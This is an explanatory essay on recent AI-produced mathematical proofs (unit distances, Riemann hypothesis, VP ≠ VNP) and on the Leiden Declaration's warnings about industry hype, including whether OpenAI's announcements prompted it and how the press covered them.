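Gowers doubted that the reassuring view would stay true for long, even if it was true in May. He bet that progress would not level off, and that AI would soon solve many problems that would be "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight". He assumed that models would keep getting more efficient, because solving many problems might otherwise cost too much. At the time, according to Castelvecchi, models could produce proofs of only three or four pages, and a researcher at Google DeepMind said that they could not yet produce one of a hundred pages.

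The number of solved problems grew quickly. OpenAI's mass release of 6 October included a proof of the unique games conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades.

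But the models had failed on most of the problems OpenAI gave them, so presumably they solved the ones that were easy for them. Some evidence for this already appeared in August, when OpenAI released its ten results. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that other models could solve some of the same problems once people knew which ones to try. He concluded that many proofs had been within reach and that nobody had asked for them.

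Some of the best-known results were also constructions, like the unit distance disproof. In September, OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down, which is closer to a counterexample than to a proof that they always work. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars" and used roughly 10,000 agents. If each agent had followed a different list of hints, they could have tried every list of 13 bits.

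In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take. The refutation is a faster algorithm, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The result is very important, but people who found Gowers's reasons for relief convincing in May could have applied the same reasoning to it.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof on 26 October of the 1991 local smoothing conjecture, which limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. Mathematicians had settled only the two-dimensional case. The new proof covers every dimension and also implies the Kakeya conjecture, another central problem in the same area. Its key step is a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*.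 That sounds more like a new idea than a lucky find, although the proof may look more ordinary once specialists have studied it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP in November. The result means that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute a certain polynomial, the permanent, in a number of steps bounded by a power of its size. A construction cannot establish this, because a proof has to rule out every such method. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow calls it, for now, the most important complexity result of the year. He writes that a long-running research programme had approached the problem through algebraic geometry, but Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. It splits the problem into two cases and handles one by diagonalization, a classical technique.

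A determined sceptic could therefore give the same explanation as for Problem 1196, that the experts had committed themselves to an unnecessarily hard approach. But that explanation becomes less reassuring each time it is needed, because if AI keeps finding easier ways to solve a field's central problems, there is reason to doubt the experts' belief that those problems need deep new ideas.

Fortnow's fellow blogger Bill Gasarch had a similar surprise within a few weeks. After OpenAI found a method for multiplying n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, Gasarch expected that either someone would improve on it or a long time without improvement would make him suspect it was the best possible. He writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that someone might prove it was. OpenAI then proved this for computation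 by arithmetic circuits.

The most famous of these results is also a proof. It establishes the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November after working on it with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that his 17 million lines of code prove the correct statement. As recently as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis.

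This result is hard to attribute to selection, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the challenge to watch. With earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, makes this argument in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

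The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) gives Alpöge's account that he steered the search toward a setting where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In Gowers's terms, an expert gave the model hints, and nobody has measured how many.

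Gowers won his bet in about six months. Local smoothing and VP ≠ VNP are the best evidence that he won, because they were central problems, the results were proofs, and the published accounts credit the mathematics to AI. Fortnow still makes an exception for the P versus NP problem, writing in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, because in 2022 he thought it was a long way from even filling in the details of his own papers.

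The autumn results do less well on Bloom's test of whether a proof has taught people something. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and they think the AI proofs fall short of this. That is too sweeping, because nine people reduced the unit distance disproof to a few pages and others have since applied it elsewhere. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas from the Riemann proof will take years.

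## What does the Leiden Declaration say about hype, and on what grounds?

Only a small part of the eleven-page Leiden Declaration is about hype. It gives more space to credit, publishing, funding and the independence of mathematics from technology companies. "Don't believe the hype" is the heading of a two-sentence recommendation to policymakers. The supporting argument appears earlier, in a list of threats to the values of mathematics.

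### Authors, endorsements and signatures

*Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, an article on Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, Cursor, reports that Harris, Ochigame and Ursula Martin of Oxford had the idea for a workshop and a joint document in a pub during a conference in Cambridge. The workshop took place in September 2025 at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, as part of a conference that drew about 60 people from ten countries. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven, then convened the 16 authors from 15 universities. Ochigame told Scientific American that he had probably never seen so much debate over such a short text. People with quite different opinions of AI had to agree on every sentence, which helps to explain why many of them are general.

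The International Mathematical Union (IMU) endorsed the Declaration on the day it appeared. In *IMU News 137*, the IMU's secretary general, Sorger (2026), called it timely and balanced but did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. *Nature* endorsed it "wholeheartedly" in an editorial of 18 June, according to the Declaration's news page. The European Mathematical Society decided against a formal endorsement. In an August notice on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, its executive committee called the text a valuable contribution but wanted the discussion to pay more attention to the opportunities AI may create.

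More than 130 people had signed the Declaration by the time of publication, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. The "over 150" in many headlines was out of date within days. By mid-June the number had passed 2,300, according to Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Washington Post, 2026). *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026), a paper from August, gives a figure of around 3,000, and the Declaration's website listed 4,445 signatories in late November. Some signatories are not professors or mathematicians, and the most recent include graduate students and a member of a medical school.

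The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* does not reject AI. It asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, take responsibility for the results, keep up with new technology and welcome people whom that technology draws to mathematics from other fields. It comes closest to opposing AI when it asks them to consider which tools to use, "or whether to use them at all". Two of the endorsements listed on its website come from organizations that promote computer-assisted proof. One is the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the main library of mathematics written in Lean. The other is an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, which described the recommendations as "intentionally modest".

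Ilka Agricola, who chairs the IMU's publishing committee, told Scientific American that AI can be "extremely useful and helpful" when people use it responsibly. She complained that this benefit was becoming small compared with "the huge mess around it", such as the flood of AI-written papers that journal editors cannot vet.

### Two sentences for policymakers

In the numbered version of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, "Don't believe the hype" is the second item for policymakers, between legal protection for authors and regulation of the AI industry. It is one of 23 numbered recommendations, of which 11 are for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organizations and non-profit funders, and four for policymakers. An unnumbered appeal to commercial AI follows the recommendations.

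The Leiden Declaration warns that the technology industry has a strong commercial incentive "to overstate the capabilities of their products". It therefore advises policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases or popular reporting of mathematical results.

This is milder than the heading. An incentive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. The advice covers journalism as well as company announcements, so an official who followed it would not base policy on a newspaper's account of the Declaration either.

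The recommendation also depends on mathematicians, since officials can only consult experts who are willing to comment. Elsewhere, the Leiden Declaration says that mathematicians have a responsibility to support serious science journalism and to explain AI-assisted results in public. It says this is especially important within a mathematician's own subfield, because outsiders cannot easily judge how deep or difficult a result is.

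News reports tended to narrow the warning. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, described it as a warning about the systems' mathematical abilities. The recommendation is about the capabilities of the industry's products in general. A reader can believe that AI is extremely good at mathematics and still think that companies oversell what else it can do.

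The Leiden Declaration does not mention OpenAI, Erdős, or any particular company, product or theorem. It also does not claim that AI proofs are generally wrong. The first threat it lists is that current techniques "can produce" plausible arguments that are unreliable or incorrect and hard to tell from real proofs. It extends this concern to the formal statements in computer-checked proofs. The argument about hype is separate, and most of it would still apply if every AI proof were correct, because a company can exaggerate the importance of a true theorem or what proving it shows about a product.

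### The argument behind the warning

The Declaration begins with five values and then describes a threat to each. The fourth value is the proper evaluation of mathematical work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. The threat to it is an argument in four steps:

1. Results reach the public through press releases and blog posts, often without a research paper or the other information that experts need to evaluate them.
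2. This practice seeks publicity "on market timelines", before mathematicians have had time to assess the work.
3. In many cases the reporting then becomes too simple. It exaggerates the significance of the automated tools and undervalues the human work that made those tools possible.
4. The public may therefore come to treat success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of how well a commercial product reasons in general.

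Anyone can check whether an announcement came with a paper, a proof or details of the method. The claim about timing is harder to check because it concerns motives. Harris told AFP that the main laboratories were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract the investment they needed to survive. AFP noted that Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had both just moved closer to stock market listings. The financial pressure was real, but a company under it may also publish early because it is proud of a result or afraid that a rival will get there first.

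The third step concerns the human work that made the tools possible, presumably including the papers and libraries on which developers train their models. The Leiden Declaration covers missing references to earlier mathematics under a different threat, about attribution. Sorger's editorial combines the two concerns. In it, Sorger warns that publicity before review can exaggerate a result's significance and obscure earlier work, and objects to an "emerging habit" of presenting results as if a company or a model had produced them autonomously.

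The fourth step matters most for policymakers, who have much more reason to care whether an AI system can be trusted with medical, legal or military decisions than how many points can lie at distance 1 from each other. Portegies told Cursor that AI companies like to suggest that a model that can solve mathematical problems can solve everything, and that artificial general intelligence is close. He called this exaggerated. In his view, AI is very good at applying ideas from one area of mathematics to another, but has much more trouble developing new theories and is more limited still outside mathematics.

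One reason for this doubt is that a computer can check a formal proof without human help, while most work outside mathematics and programming has no such automatic check. Automatic checking makes mathematics attractive to AI companies, which can generate huge numbers of problems, have a model attempt them, and train it on the results. The Declaration says the case for doing this often also rests on the assumption that skill at proving theorems will extend to general reasoning. But a model could improve much faster at proofs than at tasks where even experts disagree about the right answer.

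This is a good reason not to assume the transfer, but it is not evidence that the transfer fails. The Leiden Declaration cites no experiments on the question. Its list of threats nevertheless describes using mathematical tasks to measure general reasoning as misleading, which is a stronger claim than calling the transfer an assumption. The warning would be weaker if models that improved at mathematics also improved about as much at everything else.

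### Peer review, advertising and training data

The Leiden Declaration's main remedy for premature publicity is its fifth recommendation to mathematical organizations, which asks them to demand that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. Press releases and blog posts can have "a valuable supporting role", but they cannot replace "peer-review or community scrutiny".

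This does not forbid a company from announcing a result before a journal has accepted it, and the mention of community scrutiny leaves room for the informal checking by specialists that usually comes first in mathematics. For results that rely on automated techniques, the Leiden Declaration suggests that organizations might require a human description of the central argument, formal verification where appropriate, or an outside review before submission. It also says professional societies should be ready to step in if somebody claims a major result by unconventional means.

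AI companies don't have to follow the Leiden Declaration. The declaration acknowledges that mathematicians have a recognized standing in academic and public policy but no comparable role in corporate decisions. This may be why it addresses its warning about hype to governments, which can decide how much weight to give a press release.

In the same appeal, they describe two ways in which the industry has drawn on mathematics. One is advertising, in which public relations campaigns use mathematical results to show off commercial systems. Harris gave AFP the example of a video that OpenAI had published a week before the Declaration appeared, in which Tao praised the potential of the company's products to support research. Harris called Tao "a very generous person", but thought it unhealthy to keep turning to one mathematician as the voice of the subject. Tao himself calls the Declaration "an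 excellent starting point" in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026).

Developers also train their models, both general-purpose and specialized, on mathematical publications and formal libraries. Ochigame told Scientific American that mathematicians who never meant to contribute to AI were having their work used without their consent. The declaration adds that companies are selling some of the resulting models for purposes such as warfare and mass surveillance. On this account, an impressive proof can help sell a product unrelated to mathematics, and the mathematicians whose papers were used to train it have no say.

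### Ten "unsolved" problems in October 2025

The Declaration gives no examples of hype, though several were available by the spring of 2026. The best known also involved OpenAI and Erdős problems.

On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search", because it had "solved" Erdős Problem 339 by realizing that somebody had solved it 20 years before. Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had done this for ten problems "listed as open" and made substantial progress on another eleven. OpenAI's vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, turned this into "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which had "all been open for decades". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* gives the posts in this order.

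Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about, and "open" on his website meant only that he was unaware of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote: "This is embarrassing." Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI employees who had spread it apologized, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

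Bubeck had also made a claim of this kind. About 100,000 people saw it, and he deleted it the next day, saying readers had misunderstood him. He later said he had been excited about how GPT-5 could help researchers find and connect existing knowledge, not about AI "discovering new results on their own". In *Erdosgate*, Marcus did not believe the first post had been a misunderstanding, and asked why so many people had accepted an extraordinary claim without checking it.

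*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a paper led by OpenAI, gave a fuller account in November. It lists ten problems for which GPT-5 found a published solution and ten more for which it found notable partial progress. The researchers had asked the model to search for solutions to every problem marked as open.

Some of these searches were impressive. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper by Erdős and Ronald Graham that about 700 later works cite. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first try from a screenshot of the problem. The solution to Problem 1043 was in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and it depended on an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. Bloom called the model's ability to search the literature "useful and impressive enough" to need no exaggeration. GPT-5 also contributed a new idea to Problem 848, which the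 researchers then settled with suggestions from people on Bloom's site.

The same paper includes a subtler case of a known result being mistaken for a new one. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it gave them an elegant and correct proof of a lower bound, and they found a matching construction themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon, who later co-wrote the companion paper on unit distances, had published the result almost three years earlier. GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was identical to his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro the same question from scratch, it named Alon's paper.

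In both cases the mathematics was correct and the mistake was about who had done it. Verifying the proofs in Lean would not have helped, because Lean does not check whether somebody has already proved a theorem. Bloom could correct Weil quickly because he ran the list and knew what "open" meant on it, which is a good reason to consult experts. But Guruswami and Gopalan were experts themselves, and the model's answer still misled them for a time.

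The problem came up again in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. One of them, Problem 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). But not every company report from this period was hype. In February, Google DeepMind reported that its research agent Aletheia had autonomously solved four open Erdős problems in a study of 700, so readers could see that the success rate was well under 1%.

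### AlphaProof and the competition results

Portegies cites the wait of more than a year for a journal paper on AlphaProof's methods as an example of corporate secrecy. Google DeepMind had announced in July 2024 that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had reached silver-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Portegies told Scientific American that mathematicians now often "retreat behind closed doors" when it comes to AI proofs, because of the commercial interest.

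The delay by itself is a weak complaint, since mathematics journals often take a year or more over papers by people. The announcement also described reasonably well what the systems had done, and the proofs were in Lean, so their correctness was not in serious doubt. But outsiders lacked the reviewed account of how AlphaProof worked that they needed to judge whether its success would carry over to other problems. The example therefore supports the Declaration's point about missing information better than its point about exaggeration.

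The Olympiad of July 2025 gives a cleaner comparison because OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced the same score. Each said that its general-purpose language model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to Liu, Google DeepMind's score was officially certified, while former medallists had graded OpenAI's proofs. A policymaker reading the announcements would therefore have had better grounds for trusting Google DeepMind's score.

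### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried to replace such announcements with a test of their own. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions that had come up in their research. They had already answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or mentioned them in a talk. A model therefore could not succeed by finding a forgotten paper, as GPT-5 had done in October. The group posted its answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, after giving anyone about a week to try the questions. It took no funding, and none of its members worked for or advised AI companies.

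Before releasing the questions, the group tried many of them on GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, giving each model one attempt. The models struggled with many of the questions, though the group expected they would have done better with some back-and-forth. The companies' own research systems did well. Liu reports that experts judged about five of the solutions from OpenAI's internal model correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia.

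Even these totals are not quite comparable, because a majority vote leaves room for disagreement about individual proofs and the organizers had not set up a formal grading scheme. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the eleven, later estimated that AI had solved about six to eight of the ten questions overall. Only one solution had passed a check in Lean, and Castelvecchi reported in late May that it was still unclear whether some of the others were correct.

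First Proof supports the Declaration's complaint about timing. The questions were short, the organizers knew the answers, and many specialists were interested, yet the final score was still undecided after three months. Any total a developer announced in the first week would have been provisional. Solving about half of a set of unpublished research questions was still a considerable achievement, so the test does not support the idea that press offices invented AI's mathematical ability.

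The organizers treated the first batch as an informal experiment and used it to design a stricter one. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), they themselves tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that university teams had built on publicly available models. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade the answers, and the results came out about a week after the Declaration. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a correct solution. The graders called a few solutions "flawless", while others needed minor revisions and some were failures. Johnson writes that the project began as an attempt to regain control of a narrative that technology companies were spinning. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist and one of the organizers, told her that "of course, everybody's impressed", but that it took a lot of effort to be sure an AI's answer was right.

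## Did the announcements prompt the Declaration?

Neither announcement could have prompted the Declaration, because drafting began in September 2025, about seven months before Price gave Problem 1196 to ChatGPT and eight months before OpenAI announced its disproof. The announcements could still have influenced the final wording, and they clearly influenced the news coverage.

### How reporters connected the events

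Tangermann's Futurism article discusses Price, then OpenAI, then the Declaration, without mentioning the September workshop or the months of drafting. Its readers therefore have no reason to doubt that the mathematicians were responding to two recent claims. Scientific American and Gizmodo did not mention Price in their articles on the Declaration.

The Scientific American article opens with the shock many mathematicians felt at OpenAI's result, adds that researchers also worry about what unchecked AI will do to their field, and introduces the new guidelines with the words "To address those fears". Those fears are about AI in general, but they can easily be mistaken for fears about the announcement because OpenAI is mentioned just before. Two paragraphs later, the article says that the group had been working on the document since the previous fall.

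Siobhan Roberts was more careful in the New York Times. The blog post *Mathematicians are concerned that exploitation by the AI industry threatens the long-term …* (2026) quotes her article at length. She introduces the Declaration, remarks that the effort "comes as" AI models have been making headlines, and only then describes the disproof. Several headlines used the same construction. The Times headline was "As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution", and the Leiden Declaration's news page lists a Science article called "Mathematicians issue warning as AI rapidly gains ground". Leiden University's list of coverage gives the Ars Technica headline as "Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches". "As" can mean "while" or "because", so the wording leaves it unclear whether AI's progress prompted the warning. None of these headlines mentions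 OpenAI or a particular theorem.

Other outlets did state a cause. On 8 June, the magazine Science News published *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026). The line below the headline makes clear that the result is correct, which Futurism had left in doubt, but "sparks" gets the order of events wrong. The Chinese newspaper Wen Hui Bao blamed AI in general. Its headline, *AI引发数学家集体“抗议”，人类数学家护城河在哪里？* (吴, 2026), says that AI provoked a collective "protest" by mathematicians. Besides OpenAI's result, the article mentions eight papers produced since February with a tool called AxiomProver, and says that journals had accepted five of them.

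The Swedish newspaper Dagens ETC, under the headline "Mathematical AI Panic", suggested that the mathematicians who signed might be nervous because AI tools had settled several conjectures in recent weeks. This would explain why people signed the Declaration, not why its authors wrote it, and it is harder to rule out. Anyone who signed in June could have heard about OpenAI's result, and it may have persuaded some of them to sign, but nobody appears to have surveyed the signatories.

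Gizmodo traces the Declaration to the workshop and does not claim that the announcements prompted it. It mentions the disproof only in passing, to explain who Daniel Litt is.

### Eight months of drafting

Two of the sixteen authors give slightly different accounts of where the idea came from. Portegies traces it to the conversation in a Cambridge pub before the workshop. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University told the Rényi Institute (2026), a mathematical research centre in Budapest, that it first emerged in a working group on policy during the workshop. Both may be right, since the people in the pub planned to write some joint document and the policy group may have decided what kind. Kra says they first had in mind a text of no more than two pages. It grew to eleven over eight months of regular online meetings.

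In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) writes that the sixteen began work at the end of the workshop week. He says he first announced the project publicly on 28 October 2025, more than five months before Price's prompt. The Lorentz Center, which hosted the workshop, also traces the Declaration to it.

Harris responded to the press in June by describing a "massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics. He writes that none of the authors had advance notice of OpenAI's announcement on 20 May, and calls the sequence of two independent events "serendipitous". He also writes that they discussed when to release the Declaration for more than a month before choosing 2 June, so the discussion began in early May at the latest, before OpenAI's announcement. He does not say when they chose the date. They could have done so after the announcement, but they were already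 preparing to publish by then.

Harris was speaking for the sixteen authors, not for everyone at the Leiden workshop. Gowers attended and later co-wrote the companion paper, so at least one participant knew about the disproof before the public did. But he did not help draft the Declaration and has not signed it.

Harris also relies on what Portegies told the Dutch newspaper NRC when it asked him about the Erdős problem. Portegies said that solving a mathematical problem was clever marketing, but that the companies' real goal was not to advance mathematics. He said they were interested in it for training AI, because a model that gets better at mathematics also gets better at general reasoning. Harris thinks this answer should have put the story of cause and effect to rest "once and for all", and regrets that it appeared only in Dutch.

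It is hard to see why Portegies's answer would have settled the matter, since he was talking about the companies' motives and, in the passage Harris quotes, says nothing about when or why the Declaration was written. The answer also fits poorly with the Declaration, which treats the step from theorem proving to general reasoning as an assumption, though Portegies may only have been describing what the companies believe. Ochigame made the same point more cautiously to the Times, saying that companies train models to prove theorems because they "hope" this will improve their reasoning. The dates are much better evidence for Harris's case than this answer.

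But the dates rule out only these two announcements as the original cause, and the authors may still have cared about announcements in general. According to Scientific American, the growing stream of partly or wholly AI-written proofs was foremost in many participants' minds in September. Harris told the Times that, from his perspective, the purpose was "to recover control of the narrative" about mathematics from the AI industry, and he blamed the industry's media campaign for misrepresenting the profession's values. Kra told the Rényi Institute that companies use mathematics to back up their claims because society takes notice of it.

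So company publicity was one of the reasons for the Declaration, and the unit distance announcement was a late example of it. Ochigame told the Times that the story "follows the same pattern as many other announcements". An earlier example was the false report in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. That report came after the workshop but before Harris announced the project, so the Declaration's authors could have had it in mind for nearly all of the drafting, though none of them seems to have cited it as a reason.

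### What could have changed in the last weeks

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* states that it reflects AI technologies and mathematical practice "as of May 2026", so its drafters were evidently still updating it shortly before its release. OpenAI's announcement came 13 days before publication, which was enough time to add a sentence or sharpen a heading.

An earlier version would show whether the announcements prompted the Declaration. *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* thanks colleagues for comments on "an early draft", but no such draft appears to be public. The public archive Zenodo holds only one version, dated 2 June. No published draft or post seems to show whether the recommendation "Don't believe the hype" existed before 20 May, or before Price's result in April. Any of the sixteen authors could settle the question by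 releasing a dated draft.

In the Times article, Roberts quotes the authors as warning that companies may favour research questions for their "amenability to A.I. methods and models". The published text says "amenability to automated mathematics", and the rest of the sentence is different too. Roberts was probably working from a draft that the authors then revised, which suggests that they were still changing the wording after a reporter had seen the text. The quoted fragment has no date and comes from the passage on the autonomy of mathematics, so it is not evidence about the hype recommendation.

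It seems unlikely that the whole recommendation was added late. Ochigame told Gizmodo that the group had decided to publish only when everyone agreed on the complete text, after gathering wide feedback and debating every point in detail. Adding a recommendation in the last two weeks would have reopened that process. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Declaration on the day it came out, so it had presumably seen a nearly final text before then.

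The Declaration's contents also suggest an earlier origin. To support its warning about hype, the Declaration objects that results often reach the public without a research paper. This would be an odd complaint to make in response to the unit distance announcement, because OpenAI released a paper with that result. The first threat the Declaration lists is that AI produces convincing but wrong proofs, which would also be an odd first point in a response to that announcement, since OpenAI's proof was correct.

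In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers says he thinks this threat was less of a problem by the summer of 2026 than at the time of the workshop, because the best models invented things less often and automatic formalization was improving. He had just used an AI system to formalize a complicated paper in Lean without knowing any Lean. His comparison suggests that at least this part of the Declaration owes more to the concerns of September 2025 than to the news of May 2026.

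Price's result had been public for more than five weeks when the Declaration appeared, which left more time to react to it. But the Declaration does not mention him, and neither does Harris in his reply to the press. The passage closest to his case welcomes researchers from other disciplines and encourages mathematicians to help newcomers take part. That passage would be unlikely in a document meant to rebuke an amateur for using ChatGPT.

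The best evidence that the announcements did prompt the Declaration is the press release of 2 June, in which Ochigame names the unit distance disproof as a recent result that raises deep worries. He must have supplied that quotation after 20 May. The release also opens with the question of what happens if a proof is the work of "a proprietary AI model that academic researchers cannot access". That description fits OpenAI's internal model exactly, but it would also fit several earlier systems.

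Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration* announcement, adapted from the release, contains neither passage. It instead includes a question about "an algorithm that no one fully understands", and it does not mention OpenAI. The authors could therefore include the disproof in their publicity or leave it out without changing their argument. Its use in the press release shows how they chose to present the Declaration in June, but does not explain why they had started writing it nine months earlier.

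### The announcement's effect on the reception

Harris writes that nobody can know how the press would have covered the Declaration without OpenAI's announcement, but he imagines that editors found the story of cause and effect "irresistible". He doesn't mention that the Declaration's authors helped them tell it. Ochigame's quotation gave reporters a direct link between the two events. Roberts also reports that Ochigame thought OpenAI's proof illustrated why mathematicians needed a collective reckoning. He told her that the company had disclosed nothing about its prompts, although OpenAI had printed the prompt in its paper. Martin told her that OpenAI had put a great deal of resources into Erdős problems and "got lucky with this one".

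It was a mistake to report that OpenAI's disproof prompted the Declaration. A journalist still had good reason to lead with the disproof, which was recent, easy to picture and, according to one of the authors, a good example of what worried them.

Harris objects even more strongly to the idea that the authors were afraid. Science called the Declaration a "public cry for help", and on 5 June a host of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork called it "a very worried document". Harris thinks such descriptions insult the authors and weaken the Declaration's effect. He says outrage, disgust or indignation motivated at least some of them. Kra was milder, telling the Rényi Institute that the text was "neither a belated reaction nor a cry for help" but a wake-up call.

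"Worried" seems fair, but "cry for help" is an exaggeration. The Declaration lists threats and says a response is urgently needed. In the press release, Agricola writes that the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee is "deeply worried" and that mathematics "as we know and love it is at stake".

Reporters were more likely to misunderstand the worries behind the Declaration. Roberts asked whether people might see it as an attempt to save an outdated profession from AI. Ochigame replied that he did not expect any technology to make mathematics obsolete. He feared that a handful of corporations would use their money to impose an impoverished view of mathematics and destroy the institutions that support it. That fear does not depend on any particular proof, whereas if mathematicians were mainly afraid of being outdone, every problem solved by AI would look like a possible trigger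 for the Declaration.

Presenting the announcements and the Declaration as one story also affected how readers understood "Don't believe the hype". The phrase sounds like a judgement on the solutions when it directly follows two reports of solved problems. Martin told the Times that what AI companies were achieving was "absolutely extraordinary" and that she did not think the Declaration was challenging that. She said it was challenging "the framing" and "the behaviors around it".

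## Does the warning fit the two announcements?

Martin's distinction between what AI companies achieve and how they present it is useful for judging the two announcements. The Leiden Declaration's complaints about publicity apply to OpenAI's disproof and Price's proof to very different degrees.

| Complaint in the Declaration | Unit distance disproof | Problem 1196 |
|---|---|---|
| Results appear without a paper or the details experts need | Mostly no. The proof, prompt and companion paper came out the same day, but not the cost or the number of failures | Partly. The paper took three weeks, but the proof was public from the start |
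| Publicity comes before specialists have assessed the work | Partly. Specialists had checked the proof, but OpenAI chose them | Mostly no. Experts had read the proof before the story spread widely |
| Reports undervalue earlier human work | Partly. OpenAI left out one of the main sources | Partly. Some headlines left out the people who explained the proof |
| Success in mathematics serves as a measure of general reasoning | Yes | No. Price simply posted a proof |
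| Companies have a commercial incentive to exaggerate | Yes | Only indirectly. The proof was good publicity for a product Price did not sell |

OpenAI comes off worst on general reasoning, which is also the complaint that matters most to policymakers.

### Four claims in OpenAI's announcement

The evidence fully supports OpenAI's claim that the unit distance conjecture is false. The disproof does not depend on any one OpenAI manuscript, because the companion paper gives a simpler proof and several Lean versions exist. Liu later reported that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on planar unit distances. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal reviewers had missed, but the preprints' main conclusions survived.

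"Autonomously" is also a fair description of how the model found the proof, though not of all the checking and rewriting that followed. Some sceptics, however, understated the model's role. On 21 May, Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive" and passed on a summary by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote that OpenAI had used its model "to help identify a counterexample". The model had produced the whole proof in a single response.

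OpenAI also called this the first time AI had autonomously solved "a prominent open problem, central to a subfield of mathematics". The qualifiers matter because GPT-5.4 Pro had proved Problem 1196 without mathematical help five weeks earlier, though few people would call that problem central to a subfield.

The Robbins conjecture, an older result, is a stronger challenge to OpenAI's claim to be first. William McCune's program EQP proved it in 1996. The conjecture, about the axioms of Boolean algebra, had been open since the 1930s, and the logician Alfred Tarski had worked on it without success. OpenAI could reply that McCune had chosen the program's search settings, and that the problem was more of a famous curiosity than a central question. The claim is therefore defensible, and Gowers and Litt both rated the disproof above all earlier AI proofs. But nobody can verify it like a theorem,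 because people will disagree about which problems are "prominent" or "central".

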